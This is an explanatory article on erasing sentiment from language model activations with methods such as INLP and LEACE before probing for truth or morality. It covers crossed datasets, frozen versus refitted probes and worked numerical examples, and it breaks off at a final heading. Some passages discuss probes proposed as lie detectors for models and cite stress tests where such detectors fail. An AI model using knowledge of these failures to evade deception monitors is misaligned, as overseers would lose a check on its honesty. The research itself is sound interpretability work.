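# Removing sentiment from language model activations before probing for truth or morality

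## What it means to remove sentiment before probing for truth or morality

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier trained on these activations, called a probe, can often distinguish true statements from false ones, or right actions from wrong ones. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's internal state contains, and some have proposed using them to detect deception. But a probe can give correct answers by relying on something other than truth or morality, such as sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text or the thing it describes is. Researchers can test for this by erasing sentiment from the activations, retraining the probe and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

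In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked people to rate short first-person statements from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" averaged 9.05, and "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" averaged −8.14. A probe that separates sentences like these may be responding to moral rightness, or just as easily to pleasantness, because saving a life is good news and cheating cancer patients is bad news. Its accuracy can't show which, since either kind of probe would score close to 100%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that moral wrongs are also negative in sentiment, and they ran extra controls for this.

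*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation perfect aliasing. Two labels agree on every training example, so training a probe on one is the same as training it on the other. In the paper's example, a model plays a game in which it should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On the ally turns, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical. A probe trained only on those turns ranked the rival turns almost perfectly backwards, while a probe trained on both kinds of turn recovered the true bit without error. The game doesn't involve sentiment, but the kidney and medicine sentences have the same defect as the ally turns, because nothing in them separates the two candidate labels.

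### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer and token position. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks, and processes them in successive stages called layers. For example, the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." has one activation for "Tokyo" at layer 5 and a different one for the full stop at layer 15. In a model of typical size, each activation contains thousands of numbers.

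Which activations to probe is partly an empirical question. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on a prompt that ended with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada and stored the activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", pasted in the stored activations one at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of activations with a large effect was over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it, and they then looked for truth there. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models also represent sentiment at commas, full stops and other tokens with no emotional content of their own. Truth and sentiment are not obviously separated by depth either. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma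 (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, report that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers, and the sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues carried over best to new text at about the same depth. These studies used different models, but a researcher who probes for truth in the middle layers, over the punctuation that ends a statement, should expect to find sentiment there as well.

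A direction is a vector along which activations can vary, and the simplest way to find one is to subtract one group's average activation from another's. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with pleasantness and the second with moral rightness. If the kidney-type sentences average (4, 1) and the medicine-type sentences average (−4, −1), the mean difference is (4, 1) − (−4, −1) = (8, 2). To score an activation, we multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of this vector and add the results. An average kidney sentence scores 8×4 + 2×1 = 34 and an average medicine sentence scores −34, so a cut at zero separates them. The sentence "I treated my friends to a wonderful dinner with money I stole from a charity" is pleasant but wrong. If its activation is (4, −1), it scores 30, and the classifier labels it "right" by a wide margin.

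The general formula for the direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two classes. Tigges and colleagues applied it to film-review adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" and called the result a sentiment direction. Marks and Tegmark applied it to true and false statements, and Cho and colleagues to 48 morally good and 48 morally bad actions. Only the researchers' labels determine whether a vector is called "sentiment" or "morality", and the vector also includes whatever else differs between the two classes.

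A linear probe is slightly more general. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, w·x + b, and converts the sum into a probability. Training, usually by logistic regression, chooses the weights w and the offset b to fit the labels, so the weights need not match the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark point out that when another feature varies in the data along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, the weights learned by logistic regression tilt to reduce the interference. The two methods can also agree almost exactly. Tigges and colleagues used both to find sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

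Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier can learn much of the task itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that nonlinear probes are more prone to memorising their training labels. The review also stresses that high accuracy from any probe, even a simple one, shows that the activations carry information about a label but does not show whether the model uses that information.

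### What counts as truth, morality and sentiment

The target is the label a researcher wants to isolate. For truth, the obvious target is truth value, which is whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark study only simple factual claims and exclude correct question-answering, insincere opinions and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly. Even so, they cannot separate true statements from widely believed ones.

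A model's assent to an answer is a different label from the answer's truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives the example of a model that answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14 and then, when asked whether that answer is correct, puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes". The truth label for that answer is 0 and the assent label is 1. Lu found that when the two labels conflict, directions fitted to correctness often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

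The distinction matters because sentiment may be more closely related to assent than to truth value. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that a single dominant axis carries both "what is good" and "what is true". Their factual evidence includes judgements about alphabetical order and simple sums. A competent model will accept nearly every true statement of this kind and reject nearly every false one, so these judgements are better evidence about assent than about truth value. If they are right about the axis, erasing sentiment could badly damage an assent probe and still leave some information about truth value.

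For morality, the target here is whether an action is right or wrong, which in practice means whether human raters judge it right or wrong. Some earlier probes instead separated moral text from neutral text, which puts the kidney donor and the medicine seller in the same class, opposite a sentence such as "I boiled some water". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) argues that this is a weak test, because a model can pass it merely by detecting that morality is involved.

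Sentiment is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the tone of the wording or to how good or bad the event is. The two can conflict, as in "I am delighted to report that I sold the fake medicine", which describes a bad act in cheerful words. A sentiment direction found from film-review adjectives starts from the wording, but Tigges and colleagues showed that it also follows negation. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" changes from negative to positive over successive layers.

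Sentiment is also more closely tied to morality than to truth. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and unpleasant, while "Smoking strengthens the lungs" is false and pleasant, so truth can correlate with positive sentiment, negative sentiment or neither, depending on which factual sentences are in the dataset. Right actions nearly always sound better than wrong ones, and writing exceptions takes deliberate effort.

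### The test in five steps

The test asks whether a linear probe can still find the target once linear probes can no longer find sentiment.

1. Label. Give every sentence two labels, one for the target and one for sentiment. The ideal is a crossed dataset, in which pleasant-right, pleasant-wrong, unpleasant-right and unpleasant-wrong sentences occur equally often.
2. Erase. Apply one fixed linear edit to all the activations, chosen so that linear probes can no longer predict sentiment. Two common methods are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, which removes one probe direction after another, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, which makes a single edit of the smallest possible size.
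3. Check. Train new sentiment probes on the edited activations. If none predicts sentiment better than a constant guess, the activations have a property called linear guardedness.
4. Refit. Train a new target probe on the edited activations and compare its accuracy with the accuracy before the edit. The result is the surviving accuracy.
5. Interpret. Decide what the comparison shows about the target, the original probe and the model.

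Much of this sequence comes from amnesic probing, a procedure for testing whether a model needs a given property of its input. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the steps: confirm that a linear classifier can find the property, erase it, confirm that probing now fails, and measure the effect on the model's performance. The sentiment test replaces the last step with a second probe, for truth or morality. It therefore measures how well truth or morality can still be recovered from the activations, but gives no direct evidence about how the model uses that information.

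A probe's accuracy after sentiment is erased means little without a comparison. Belinkov illustrates this by asking whether a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 is high or low. If chance is 50%, a truth probe that scores 80% after erasure has lost almost nothing if it started at 82%, but a good deal if it started at 99%.

A probe's accuracy after sentiment is removed can be misleading. The target may not be separate from sentiment even if accuracy holds up, and the probe may not have been relying on sentiment even if accuracy falls. Most of what follows explains when each of these errors occurs.

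A probe can stay accurate after sentiment is removed because the sentiment labels were too narrow. Labels based on wording, for instance, may leave in information about how good the described event is. The probe can also stay accurate because it depends on some third property. In the statements about cities that Marks and Tegmark used, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, and erasing sentiment would not remove that correlation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that its own truth probes may similarly track coherence or likelihood.

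Accuracy can also fall because of the dataset, regardless of how the model represents sentiment or morality. If the dataset contains only kidney-type and medicine-type sentences, each sentence's "pleasant" label matches its "right" label. Any edit that stops linear probes from predicting the sentiment label must then stop them from predicting the moral label too, in every model.

### Refitted and frozen probes

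The fourth step calls for a new probe, refitted to the edited activations, to test whether the target can still be predicted linearly after erasure. A frozen probe, which is trained before erasure and applied unchanged to the edited activations, tests something else. Its loss of accuracy shows how much that particular probe depended on what the edit removed.

Frozen and refitted probes can give opposite results. In the earlier example of activations with two numbers, a probe with weights (1, 0) uses only pleasantness, yet it separates the kidney sentences from the medicine sentences. Deleting the first number changes the averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The frozen probe then gives every sentence a score of zero, and its accuracy drops to chance. A refitted probe puts its weight on the second number and separates the sentences perfectly. The original probe relied entirely on pleasantness, even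 though moral rightness is recoverable without it. High accuracy after refitting therefore does not rule out that the original probe relied on pleasantness, which matters to anyone already using that probe.

The case for refitting goes back to the first work on concept erasure, which tried to remove gender from word embeddings (fixed vectors that each represent one word). Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed it from words that should be neutral. This eliminated the bias as they originally measured it, by projection onto the gender direction. But when Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, trained a new nonlinear classifier on the treated vectors, it recovered the words' former gender association with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before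 treatment.

Refitting also has a weakness, because each new probe may settle on a different direction. Jayabahu gave one model 14 variants of a system prompt and scored truth probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with label 1 gets a higher score than one with label 0 (0.5 is guessing). On the rival turns, probes refitted for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both the refitted and the frozen probe were perfect on held-out ally turns, but on the same rival turns the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

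Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a task where the model had to infer the bit, they fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. The gap between frozen and refitted probes is also hard to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe frozen at the start of further training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The frozen probe's larger drop shows that it fitted the later activations less well, but not whether the information had moved to a new direction or disappeared. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe side by side.

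## Choosing sentences and labels that separate sentiment from truth and morality

Because erasure can't separate two labels that always agree, the test needs a crossed dataset. For truth, two diseases are enough to fill all four combinations:

| | Pleasant | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Vaccines have freed the world from smallpox. | Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. |
| **False** | Vaccines have freed the world from malaria. | Smallpox kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. |

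Each disease and each claim occurs once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so no single word predicts truth. Sentiment depends only on the claim. A full dataset needs hundreds of such sets on different topics, and a researcher should discard any set that loses a sentence, because sentiment and truth would again be partly correlated.

Negation is a quicker way to fill the table. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses factual statements in affirmative and negative versions, where the negation reverses the truth label. Negating the false, pleasant claim "Vaccines have freed the world from malaria" gives a true, grim one. One true and one false pleasant claim, together with their negations, fill all four cells. But every grim sentence then contains "not", so erasing sentiment would erase negation too. Starting half of the sets from grim claims fixes this.

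Crossing two labels doesn't remove other shortcuts. An easy check is to train a classifier on the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, using counts of short word sequences. On most of the datasets, the classifier predicts truth at close to chance, but when trained on "larger than" comparisons, it got every "smaller than" comparison wrong. The published activation probe scored 0.07 on the same transfer in Llama-2-13B and 0.55 in Llama-2-70B, so in the smaller model the probe may have learned little more than the word classifier did.

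Breaking a correlation in the training data can also fix a probe without erasure. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained a probe on true and false statements about cities and translations, then tested it where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Its AUROC was 0.105, so it mostly ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones. They then trained a probe on data that also included a third topic and questions with an instruction to answer falsely, and it scored 1.000. That test closely resembles the added data, but the new probe also did better on falsehoods from role-played characters (0.976 against 0.885). Sentiment was not among the confounders they tested. In one model, a different probe passed all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 on the role-play data, so other confounders probably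 remain.

### Why the moral table is harder to fill

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | I taught my neighbour's son to swim, and he shrieked with joy. | I held my daughter still while the doctor stitched her leg, and she screamed. |
| **Wrong** | What a laugh we had when we locked the new boy out in the snow! | I locked my son out in the snow, and he sobbed until dawn. |

The good or harm an act does largely determines both whether it is right and whether it is pleasant. Sentences about right but unpleasant acts, or wrong but pleasant ones, therefore need added detail, such as a benefit that justifies the pain or a person who enjoys the wrong. Even with such additions, the morality and valence labels stay correlated. When Cho and colleagues put pleasant circumstances around wrong acts and unpleasant ones around right acts, the correlation fell from 1.00 to only 0.57 in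 one set of sentences and 0.67 in another.

The columns of the table above also mix how pleasant an event is with how cheerfully it is told. The stitches sentence is unpleasant because the event hurts, while the snow sentence is pleasant only because the speaker tells it cheerfully. If the columns recorded how pleasant the event was for the boy, the snow sentence would move to the right and leave its cell empty. The earlier example of a dinner paid for with stolen charity money could fill that cell, but only if the raters think of the diners and not of the people the charity would have helped.

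### Three things called sentiment

Besides the tone of the words and the pleasantness of the event, the word "sentiment" can refer to someone's approval of the event. Two sentences from the moral table show how the three come apart, assuming that the model judges the acts as most people would:

| Label | Locking the boy out (wrong) | Holding the daughter still (right) | What erasure would target |
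|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the words | Positive | Negative | Cheerful or gloomy phrasing |
| Pleasantness of the event | Negative | Negative | Pain, loss, comfort and enjoyment |
| The model's approval | Negative | Positive | The moral verdict |

Raters don't separate these meanings unless told to. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) labelled 1,592 newspaper quotations, and at first their annotators agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% when the annotators marked only the sentiment towards the person or thing being discussed and ignored whether the news itself was good or bad. It reached 81% once they also stopped interpreting the quotation or using background knowledge. An eraser trained on the first set of labels would have removed an unknown mixture of the three meanings.

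*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) offers a usable rubric for rating the pleasantness of an event. Raters score questionnaire items from 1 (extremely unpleasant) to 7 (extremely pleasant) and are told to ignore whether agreeing with the item is morally correct. A separate scale covers how favourably the item portrays the person. For example, a private struggle can be unpleasant but still make a sympathetic impression.

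Erasing tone is the mildest of the three. It would target "What a laugh we had" but could leave much of the information about a child in the snow, so a moral probe might still work by detecting harm. Erasing pleasantness is a tougher test because the refitted probe would have to rely on things like intention, consent and justification. A fall in accuracy would then be ambiguous even with perfectly crossed data, because if harm is part of what makes an act wrong, the eraser has removed part of the target along with the confounder.

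Erasing approval makes the test almost meaningless for morality, because the approval labels in the table match the moral labels. A label for the speaker's approval would instead follow the tone, since the speaker in the snow sentence is delighted.

For truth, the corresponding risk is that the eraser removes the model's assent to a claim. Lu and colleagues derived their shared axis for the good and the true from whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported or opposed 175 value statements. Positions along this axis correlated at 0.964 with positions on an axis for the valence of single words, and at 0.995 with positions on a truth axis for simple claims about alphabetical order. The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared axis than it looks, because any two axes that split statements into the same two tight clusters will correlate at nearly 1.

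The prompt can also mix sentiment with agreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares statements on their own, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with prompts that ask whether the statement is correct and end in "Answer:". At the end of such a prompt, the model is about to give a verdict. Sentiment labels collected with a question such as "Is this good news?" may therefore identify a general yes-or-no direction. Using the sentences alone for both the eraser and the probe reduces this risk.

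### One sentiment label, several representations

Even a clear label may not correspond to a single direction. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write short event outlines, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote out each outcome eight ways, once in each of four styles (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The 221 complete outlines gave 3,536 texts. For each matched pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's, then averaged these differences over the training outlines to get a shared sentiment direction.

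On new events, the average difference pointed almost exactly along the shared direction, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975 across versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Individual pairs matched the direction far less closely. It typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a pair's difference, so removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. Much of the remainder is presumably specific to each event and averages out. But some was systematic, because a simple classifier could identify the style or audience from it better than it could with shuffled labels.

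The remainder's length reflects any difference between two activations, so a long remainder doesn't prove that sentiment is still predictable. But it suggests that an eraser trained only on casual text may miss some of the sentiment in formal text. The safest design uses the same mix of styles in all four cells.

A direction can also follow a different part of the text than the researcher intended. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, placed models in a text maze where an unavoidable wind carries the player to a reward tile (+15 points) or a punishment tile (−15). In half of the runs, a sentence announced the destination three steps ahead, and the other half were identical except for the missing announcement. Li and colleagues used the mean difference between good and bad outcomes as a "valence" direction.

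The direction kept at least 87% of its advantage over chance in every model when it was trained on scores reported in numbers and tested on scores reported in words. It transferred much less well when the history changed. In Qwen3-4B, a direction trained on announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on announced runs and 0.580 on unannounced ones, although both kinds of run stated the same score change after the wind. It therefore kept (0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) = 24% of its advantage. In the other models, the direction kept between 30% and 55%.

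Part of that loss in Qwen3-4B comes from a weaker signal, since even a direction trained on the unannounced runs reached only 0.670. A weaker signal doesn't explain the loss in GPT-oss-20B, where the outcome was still easy to read from the unannounced runs, but along a different direction. A direction trained on those runs scored 0.942 on them, while the direction trained on the announced runs scored 0.711.

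Li and colleagues then edited the announced transcripts of Qwen3-4B. Swapping the good and bad announcements removed 109% of the gap between good and bad outcomes, slightly reversing it. Swapping the sentences that reported the landing removed only 18%. This comparison somewhat favours the announcement, because the landing sentence gave only a coordinate and the model had to work out what was there. The runs with an explicit score don't have that weakness.

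In the maze, events happen to the model as a player, which is quite different from rating a sentence about malaria. But the same mistake is easy to make with moral sentences. If the pleasantness always comes from a cheerful opening clause, the eraser may learn to remove the opening clause and leave the pleasantness of the act itself. Varying where the pleasant information appears guards against this.

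### Choosing a layer and a token position

The eraser and the probe must use activations from the same layer, and no single depth is best for sentiment in every model. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, built vectors for 171 emotions in two models and compared the main axis of variation among them with human valence ratings. In Gemma-4-E4B the correlation peaked at 0.83 in layer 16 of 42 and weakened in later layers. In Apertus-8B it stayed near zero through the first half of the network and reached 0.76 in layer 31 of 32. They tracked only the main axis, so valence may still be readable where the correlation is low. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions generally became easier to separate towards the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Venkatesh (2026), in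 *Negative Before Positive*, located negative outcomes in early layers and positive outcomes in middle to late ones.

Because the question is about the target, it makes sense to choose the layer where the target probe works best before erasure, then confirm that sentiment is also readable there. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* picks the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. Von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out validation data. For two of their ten probes, this rule selected layers 4 and 5 of a 70-billion-parameter model, and they replaced those with later layers that did better on a separate role-play dataset. A probe that works best at a very early layer may be detecting wording instead of the target.

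Researchers also have to reduce each sentence to one vector. Some take the activation at the last token, while others use mean pooling, which averages over all the tokens. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses mean pooling for its moral probes. Every emotional word contributes to a mean-pooled vector, so it probably reflects tone more strongly. The last token depends more on what the model has already combined from the sentence. Du and colleagues found that their shared direction left most of each pair's difference unexplained under both methods, though it explained somewhat more at the last token (19% to 30%) than with mean pooling (17% to 19%).

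The last token should also be the same in every sentence, or the probe may respond to the final word. Von Klinski and colleagues use the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which carries little meaning. The eraser must use the same kind of activations as the probe, whether last-token or averaged, because removing sentiment from averaged activations doesn't guarantee that it is removed from the last token's.

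### How many sentences, and which ones for each step

An activation often has more entries than the dataset has sentences. With 2,048 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 96 sentences perfectly, including a random one, so training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the label.

A small sample also makes the eraser less accurate. Suppose there are n independent sentences, half of them pleasant, and each of the d entries varies with standard deviation σ within a class. Each class average then has variance 2σ²/n per entry, and the difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/n. Over all d entries, the random part of the estimated sentiment direction has a typical length of 2σ√(d/n). With d = 2,048, this is about 9σ for 100 sentences and 1.4σ for 4,000. If the true difference between pleasant and unpleasant sentences is 3σ long, the estimated direction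 has a cosine of about 0.90 with the true one for 4,000 sentences, but only 0.31 for 100, so an eraser built from 100 sentences would mostly remove noise.

This arithmetic gives only a rough estimate, because real activations are less tidy and the sentences may not be independent, as it assumes. Sixteen versions of one event provide far less information than sixteen different events, so the number of events matters more than the number of texts.

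The sentences should then go into three separate groups, one to fit the eraser, one to train the target probe and one for the final test. An eraser fitted on the test sentences can remove their accidental patterns as well as their sentiment, which makes the erasure look more complete than it would be on new text. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, usually set aside from the probe's training group.

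All versions of an event must stay in the same training, development or test group. In the vaccine table, suppose we train a probe on every sentence except the false one about smallpox killing people. The probe scores a sentence by adding a weight for the disease to a weight for the claim, and it learns to score true sentences +1 and false ones −1. Smallpox plus "freed" is +1, malaria plus "kills" is +1, and malaria plus "freed" is −1. Smallpox plus "kills" must then score 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, so the probe confidently classifies this false sentence as true. In other datasets, splitting an event between training and test raises accuracy instead, because the probe has already been trained on other versions of the event. Du and colleagues avoid both problems by assigning whole outlines to training, development and test (155, 33 and 33). Li and colleagues keep every run of a maze layout together,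 and in their main comparisons they fit directions on 100 layouts and test them on another 200.

### Film reviews or the target sentences

A researcher could instead fit the eraser on film reviews, which are plentiful and already labeled for sentiment. A review's sentiment has no built-in link to whether a statement about malaria is true, so this eraser is less likely to remove the target.

Removing a sentiment direction learned from a different kind of text is also more likely to leave sentiment behind. Tigges and colleagues learned sentiment directions from template film reviews and swapped the activation along each direction between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b. The best direction reversed the model's answer for 100% of the template reviews but only 53.5% of real ones. For a direction from logistic regression, the figures were 86.4% and 16.8%. Sentences about moral acts differ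 more from the template reviews than real film reviews do. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence axis recovered from emotional stories depended even on which model had written the stories.

Film reviews also mix sentiment with approval. "I thought this movie was incredible" is both cheerful in tone and a favourable verdict, so an eraser trained on such sentences may remove part of the moral verdict or the model's assent.

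The main version of the test should use an eraser fitted on crossed target sentences, which avoids most of these problems. An eraser fitted on film reviews is useful as a second version. If the target can still be decoded after the film-review eraser is applied, but not after the one fitted on target sentences, the film-review eraser may have left the relevant sentiment in place. The first step is then to train new sentiment probes on the target sentences after each edit.

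## Removing sentiment one direction at a time with iterative nullspace projection

The simplest way to erase sentiment is to remove a single direction from every activation. If u is a sentiment direction scaled to length 1, the dot product x·u measures how far an activation x extends along it, and the edit subtracts that part:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then x·u = 7 and x′ = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The edit does not change the component of x orthogonal to u, so a refitted probe can use any sentiment information there.

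### Removing one sentiment direction

Removing one direction can make a model much worse at classifying sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, gave Pythia-2.8b sentences from film reviews, each followed by "Review Sentiment:", and kept only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. When they removed a sentiment direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

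Projecting out a single sentiment direction may barely affect the performance of a retrained probe. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, and ran 50 paraphrases of each through Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each story and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Position along this "valence axis" alone separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.832. A logistic regression probe on the full activations scored 0.909. After they projected out the axis and retrained the probe, it scored 0.907. That small loss was still well beyond what removing random directions caused, so the axis does carry sentiment, but the probe could recover nearly all of it from the rest of the activations.

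The Pythia result shows how much the model's answers depended on one direction, since nobody retrained the model to use another, while the Qwen result shows how much sentiment a new probe could still find. The size of the gap between the results means little because the models and axes differ. Tigges and colleagues searched for the direction that most changed the model's answers when they swapped its value between texts, whereas the valence axis came from emotional stories, without using the model's answers.

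Radwan (2026) offers a closer comparison in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. He built valence axes in much the same way in three other models, removed them at every layer and token, and scored the result with a frozen sentiment classifier. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84.4% to 68.6% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 87.6% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

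Part of such a drop may come from a misplaced threshold. The edit sets the component along the axis to zero, not to its average value. If the average is far from zero, the edit shifts the scores of all sentences the same way, and a frozen classifier can then put nearly all of them in one class. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would be about 50%, however much sentiment remains. A refitted probe avoids this by learning a new threshold, which is one more reason to refit before interpreting any accuracy figure, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) advises.

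### The algorithm

If a new probe can still find sentiment after one direction is gone, the obvious response is to remove the new probe's direction too. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this until no linear probe works:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the activations, and call its weight vector w.
2. Form the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by P removes its component along w. What remains lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum w·x is zero.
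3. Multiply all the activations by P, including the held-out ones.
4. Train a new classifier on the edited training activations and test it on the edited held-out ones. If it beats the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the commoner label, go back to step 2 with the new w.

The final eraser is the product of all the matrices. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new w is at right angles to the earlier ones. This holds because a standard regularised classifier's weights are a weighted sum of its training activations, and after an edit those activations contain nothing along the directions already removed. The product therefore removes all the directions at once. With two sentiment labels, each pass removes one dimension, so 35 passes would leave 4,061 of 4,096 dimensions.

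Learning the directions from data works much better than choosing them by hand. In one test on word vectors, a classifier initially identified words' gender associations with 100% accuracy. Ten INLP passes reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%.

### Two passes by hand

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dataset has four sentences, one for each combination of truth and sentiment:

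| Sentence | Original | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, pleasant | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| False, pleasant | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| False, grim | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| True, grim | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

The first number is 1 for pleasant sentences and −1 for grim ones. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, therefore has weights in the direction w = (1, 0). The gap along the first number is 2, and no other direction gives a wider one. The projection matrix is

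P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw) = [[0, 0], [0, 1]],

which sets the first number to zero and keeps the second.

Sentiment is still partly predictable after this pass. The pleasant sentences now have second numbers 0 and 4, and the grim ones have 0 and −4. A threshold of 2 classifies three of the four correctly, or 75%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same class. The second classifier can only use the second number, so its direction is (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for every sentence, and INLP stops.

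INLP has also removed the information about truth. Before erasure, a probe with weights (1, −1) gave the true sentences scores of 1 and 3 and the false ones scores of −3 and −1, so it classified every sentence correctly. The best refitted truth probe is 75% accurate after the first pass and 50% after the second. This happens even though the dataset is perfectly crossed, so crossing alone doesn't protect the target from INLP. Real activations have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so the damage is usually slower.

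### Choosing the classifier and the stopping point

INLP works with any linear classifier, but the choice of classifier affects how much each pass removes. An SVM's direction depends only on the sentences nearest the boundary between the classes (and any on the wrong side of it). In the example, the sentences at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) determine the direction. The two at 4 and −4 don't affect it, although they carry most of the sentiment that remains after the first pass.

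Regularisation, which penalises large weights, changes this. With a very strong penalty and classes of equal size, the weights of an SVM or a logistic regression point along the difference between the class averages, so every sentence affects the direction. With a weak penalty, and activations that have more entries than there are sentences, the classifier can fit accidental patterns, and that pass of INLP removes noise. A stronger penalty should therefore make each pass more effective, which can be checked by measuring held-out accuracy.

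The stopping rule also needs to allow for noise. On 1,000 balanced held-out sentences, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 51.5% is no reason for another pass. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) stop when successive classifiers consistently perform at the majority rate. Because the held-out sentences help decide when to stop, the final check for remaining sentiment should use different sentences.

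Ravfogel and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes: 35 for word vectors and 300 for activations from the language model BERT. If those activations had 768 entries, as in the standard smaller version, 300 passes would remove 39% of the dimensions. A fixed number is simple to report, but the procedure can continue long after the classifiers have stopped detecting anything.

Stopping as soon as accuracy on the main task falls makes no sense here, because the test is meant to measure the fall in the target probe's accuracy. This rule can also stop INLP when partial erasure has made a frozen classifier depend on the property being removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, started with a classifier that detected number words in a sentence and ignored the sentence's length, then used INLP to erase length. In a dataset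 where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length altered its predictions by about 25 percentage points.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest training each pass on examples from one randomly chosen target class, a refinement that suits the sentiment test well. It reduces the problem that sentiment can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among the true sentences alone. For truth, some passes would use only true sentences and others only false ones, so a classifier couldn't use truth to predict sentiment.

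### How repeated projection can damage the target

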